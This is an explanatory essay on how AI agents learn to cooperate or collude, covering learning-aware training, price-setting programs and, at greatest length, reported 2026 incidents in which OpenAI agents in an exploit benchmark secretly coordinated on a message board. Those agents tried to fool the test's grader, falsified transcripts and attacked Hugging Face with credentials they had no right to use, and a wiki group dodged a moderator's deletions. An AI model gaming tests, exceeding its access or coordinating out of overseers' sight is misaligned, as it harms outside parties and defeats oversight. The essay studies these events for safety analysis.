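Written rules can work without enforcement. In the catering contracts that Sajja and Zimmermann's team studied, an instruction not to breach first greatly reduced breaches. That instruction named a specific act that the model could easily recognise. The ban on collusion told firms to maximise their own profit but not to specialise in ways that created a monopoly, and a firm could easily see making more of its cheaper product as ordinary good business. Monitoring settled what counted as a violation, and sanctions penalised violations.

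The third regime is very close to human-style law. Software took the place of the court, but people wrote the rules and chose the fines.

### Programs that shape each other's learning

Some researchers have tried to get learning programs to cooperate without outside rules. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). An ordinary program learns what works best against its partner's current behaviour, while a LOLA program also calculates how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns next. For example, if the carpenter's program rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the café owner's program will learn to cooperate more, which benefits the carpenter.

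Weis and colleagues explain that this approach requires rigid assumptions about how the partner learns. The assumptions also become inconsistent if the partner makes the same kind of calculation. Other methods avoid this by having one program learn slowly while it watches another learn quickly, but researchers must assign the two roles in advance.

Weis and colleagues at Google found a simpler way. They trained neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple programs chosen at random, each with fixed probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The networks weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves and adapt during the game. The networks learned to cooperate with one another.

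The researchers then studied the process in stages. A network trained only against the simple programs learned to find the best response to whatever partner it met, which made it easy to exploit. A second network, trained against a fixed copy of the first, learned to make cooperation the first network's best response while keeping a larger share of the gains for itself. The café owner did something similar when he cheated in every third exchange and the carpenter still did better by staying honest. When two of these exploitative networks trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

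Training with a variety of partners was essential for cooperation. Networks that trained only against another learning network ended up defecting. Networks that were told what kind of partner they had also ended up defecting, because they no longer needed to learn to adapt during a game.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large AI models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also train on varied material and adapt to what they see. This has not been tested. Their networks were small and played only one game, in which each network could see exactly what the other had done.

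### Cooperation at other people's expense

A method that teaches programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma might also teach sellers to keep prices high. In the two-product example, dividing the market raises the firms' combined profit by about $356 a round. But their customers lose more, about $444, because some pay higher prices and others no longer buy.

Cooperation and collusion can therefore rely on the same behaviour. A seller that answers a rival's price cut with a brief price war and then raises its price again is using the same kind of policy that lets two traders recover from a lost parcel. The seller's policy is collusive because of its effect on people outside the arrangement, and a program that learns only from its own profits has no information about that effect.

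Competition law is supposed to protect those people, but it usually targets explicit agreements. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied made no agreements and left no messages for an investigator to find. The researchers suggest that authorities could instead demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

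Making agents more trustworthy toward one another wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke its promise, it harmed the two other sellers but saved its customers a cent a bottle. If all three had kept their word, every customer would have paid at least $2.15.

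## OpenAI agents that organised themselves on message boards in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages during a test. Over the next five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and made rules about who could change what. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in Rehm's fishery or CoopEval, they had no voting procedure, ready-made contracts or software to enforce their agreements.

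### How investigators reconstructed the events

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They estimate that this covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

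OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, removed some details and allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models whose agents had joined the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found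 was a small, obvious test. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

### How the agents found one another

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used.

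On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but it never attracted as many users. Choosing a board was a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because each agent gained most by posting where the others were.

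Smaller conventions spread in the same way. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. This time others copied it, and one mailbox eventually held 124 items.

About half the messages that the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, and about a quarter asked questions. Only about one in twenty assigned work, announced a plan or told others to wait.

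### How they divided the work

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. But they expected the test's marking software to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the following days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. The board helped discoveries spread, but it also allowed hundreds of agents to base their work on the same mistake.

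About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, which allowed it to run for much longer. PHASEONE10841 sent the newcomer its notes so that the work could continue after its own run ended. The newcomer decided to delegate work and became the board's most prominent coordinator.

While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% at first and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

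Other agents issued about nine in ten assignments, and this agent had no evident way to make anyone obey, so Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) overstates its power by calling it the "new boss" of a sprawling hierarchy. The agent also didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find information there about how the test was marked, and when one of them found a way in on 11 July, hundreds dropped other projects to help.

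More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By its classification, 97 wanted information about the marking software or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most agents seem to have joined without needing an order, because they expected the attack to be useful.

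### Rules without penalties

Hundreds of agents working on the same files and tools soon got in one another's way. They began naming an "owner" for a file or project, posting "HOLD" to tell others to wait, and posting "VETO" or "STOP" to block an action.

These rules sometimes worked well. One team had agreed that only agent B could write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Agent D had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. D recalled how long a teammate had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and left the restored file unchanged. Without a judge, the team had settled a question its rule didn't cover by following precedent and giving notice.

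At other times the same rules failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten a shared collection of code despite its HOLD, which meant an upcoming job would run the wrong program. It decided to change the code back and post a veto. A third noted that many agents were ignoring a hold, but followed it anyway.

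Wijk and colleagues describe agents that complained, pleaded or tried to reverse one another's changes, but none that lost help or access to the board for breaking a rule. A boycott like the Maghribi traders' would have been hard to organise, because any agent could post under a new name and most had only days left to run. The board therefore had rules and some ways to resolve conflicts, but no reliable way to punish agents that broke the rules.

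### Impostors and signatures

Anyone could also post under somebody else's name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. Another agent wondered in its reasoning whether an impostor was doing this on purpose.

A coordinator then began to digitally sign its messages. To do this, an agent keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which others can use to check that a message came from the holder of the secret key. Other agents adopted the idea within hours. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages.

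Signatures made it harder to forge a "go" or a "veto", but they proved only that two messages came from the same agent. They couldn't show who had published the first key or whether that agent deserved trust. Hadfield's proposed register would tie an AI agent's name to a person or company that could pay damages, which these signatures did not do. At least one agent also acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. Still, agents that found the board after 13 July also took up signing, so the practice outlasted many of the runs in which it began.

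### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, the agents wanted to know what happened after one of them submitted its answer, but submitting ended its run. An agent could arrange for information to reach the board afterwards, but it wouldn't benefit, and a fault could make it fail its task.

The main coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, mostly among those with little budget left. Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that its chances were already spoiled, that the results would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The reluctant agent's reasoning ends with a decision to go ahead, though it isn't certain that it did. In another experiment, a volunteer agreed to try something that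 might permanently crash its system. It never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the secret code in a way they expected the marking software to penalise. Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and adds 3 for the others, so it would volunteer even if it valued another agent's pass only 1% as much as its own. An agent with a 90% chance of passing would volunteer only if it valued another agent's pass at least 30% as much as its own.

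Individual agents behaved consistently with this calculation. One agent had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early after concluding that its chance of passing was probably already near zero. By contrast, the agent that first proposed sending information back after submission removed its own device minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the experiment would add.

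### Objections and outsiders

Agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity there was malicious. Another kept using credentials it had no right to use, but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

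The board's rules occasionally protected outsiders. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. But a different agent found some credentials, noted that nobody on the board had put a hold on them, and took this to mean it was free to see what they could open. Some agents treated the board as an authority on what they could do to people who had no say in it. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the people Dai worried about, outside an order that AIs had made for themselves.

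### A separate group on a public wiki

An earlier group of agents met on public wikis, mainly DSEwiki, a little-used German-language site. The independent researchers behind collusion.wiki found about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 self-chosen names. They believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. TechSpot reports lower figures for the dataset the researchers published, with 14,666 edits and 3,103 names between 11 May and 2 July.

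The researchers could read only the agents' posts, not their reasoning. They attribute the posts to OpenAI partly because 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSEwiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. About half the accounts also had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

The agents appear to have been answering timed questions about statistics, usually five in a row. They had plenty of time for the first but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others, and many received questions that other agents had already answered. An agent could therefore help the next one a great deal with almost no effort. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* quotes an agent asking anyone further along the same sequence to add the later questions. Another agent advised others to post what they had learned before giving their last answer, because that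 answer would end their session.

These exchanges required much less organisation than the work on the July board, where one agent's results often determined what another did next. However, a human moderator had authority over the wiki and began removing the posts on 2 June, according to Simon Willison's timeline of the episode. On 19 June, agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". They treated the deletions as an obstacle, much as the other group treated the rules of its test.

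Activity stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site, and resumed only briefly in early July. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. If so, OpenAI used its control of the computers to stop the activity after the moderator's rules had failed to do so.

Other groups may have gone unnoticed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by September, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a few posts, and much of the activity has not been independently confirmed.

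### Why the agents cooperated

Agents in both groups lost little by sharing because an answer or a way to cheat isn't used up when someone else uses it. Agents on GovSim's lake had to leave fish uncaught, but an agent on the July board could post a discovery and still use it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and found very few explicit trades. Having little to lose by sharing explains most of the messages, but not why agents took orders from strangers or risked their own tasks.

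The agents' similarity probably also helped them coordinate. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood terse messages that would have been hard for an outsider to understand, perhaps because the same model had written them while working on the same kind of task. Similar models also tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

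The noze article explains the wiki using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a place where people who can't communicate meet because each expects the others to find it obvious. That could explain how agents found the same wiki, but similar agents don't necessarily help one another once they meet. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time. In a third, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, and only 117 jobs got through.

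Training best explains why the agents were willing to take orders. OpenAI trains its models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks under another agent's direction. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks this training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. Redwood Research also argues that such training can lead to unsanctioned coordination, although the staff who wrote its analysis had no access to OpenAI's data.

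According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, agents had been using a message board during training since May, and training reinforced the habit because it helped them score higher. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, but the model would have kept the habit it had already learned. If this account is right, the agents improvised their rules in July, but training had already made them ready to look for one another and cooperate.

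The agents on the board were also a skewed sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The high share of board members who joined the attack is therefore weak evidence of what the other agents would have done.

The available evidence can't show how much each of these causes contributed. Researchers could compare versions of the model trained with and without subagent work, or give the agents tasks in which helping others put them at a disadvantage. But OpenAI says it has deactivated the main model and that even its own researchers can't use it.

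### Many agents or one system

Yudkowsky and Soares propose counting copies that don't seriously compete as one AI. By that definition, much of the July board was one AI writing to itself, because almost all the agents ran on the same model and a general way to cheat would have helped all of them.

The agents behaved like a single system when they exchanged discoveries, but more like separate ones when one of them had to make a sacrifice. Each agent had its own task and its own chance of passing, and some hesitated when the group's interest conflicted with theirs. They had to recruit volunteers and remind them of their promises, which a single system shouldn't need to do. They also had to guard shared files against one another.

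In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model had conflicting tasks. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work with malicious software and sometimes locked one another out of the computer.

The outcome depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. Even agents with identical weights may therefore need someone to settle disputes when their instructions conflict. The agents on the July board rarely faced that problem because nearly all of them had the same goal.

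### Whether rivals' models would cooperate

Another developer's model has also coordinated without permission. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate. But these were again copies of one developer's model, and neither of the OpenAI groups is known to have included a competitor's agents.

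Some of the cooperation might continue in a group of agents from different developers. Another developer's agent, if stuck on the same impossible task, would also lose little by posting what it knew. But it might have more trouble with the terse messages, and it might not have learned to accept assignments from other agents.

Trust would be a bigger problem. The July board had no way to expel an agent that posted false discoveries, and a signature would show only that the same unknown agent had posted them all. Models also differ in how well they detect lies. Anthropic had agents make decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, two Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

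Agents from rival developers could also have a reason to lie. If only the highest-scoring agent gained anything, posting a real solution would help a competitor and posting a false one would hurt it. Sharing would then put an agent at a disadvantage, as cooperating does in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents would need some way to deter cheating, which those on the July board never developed.
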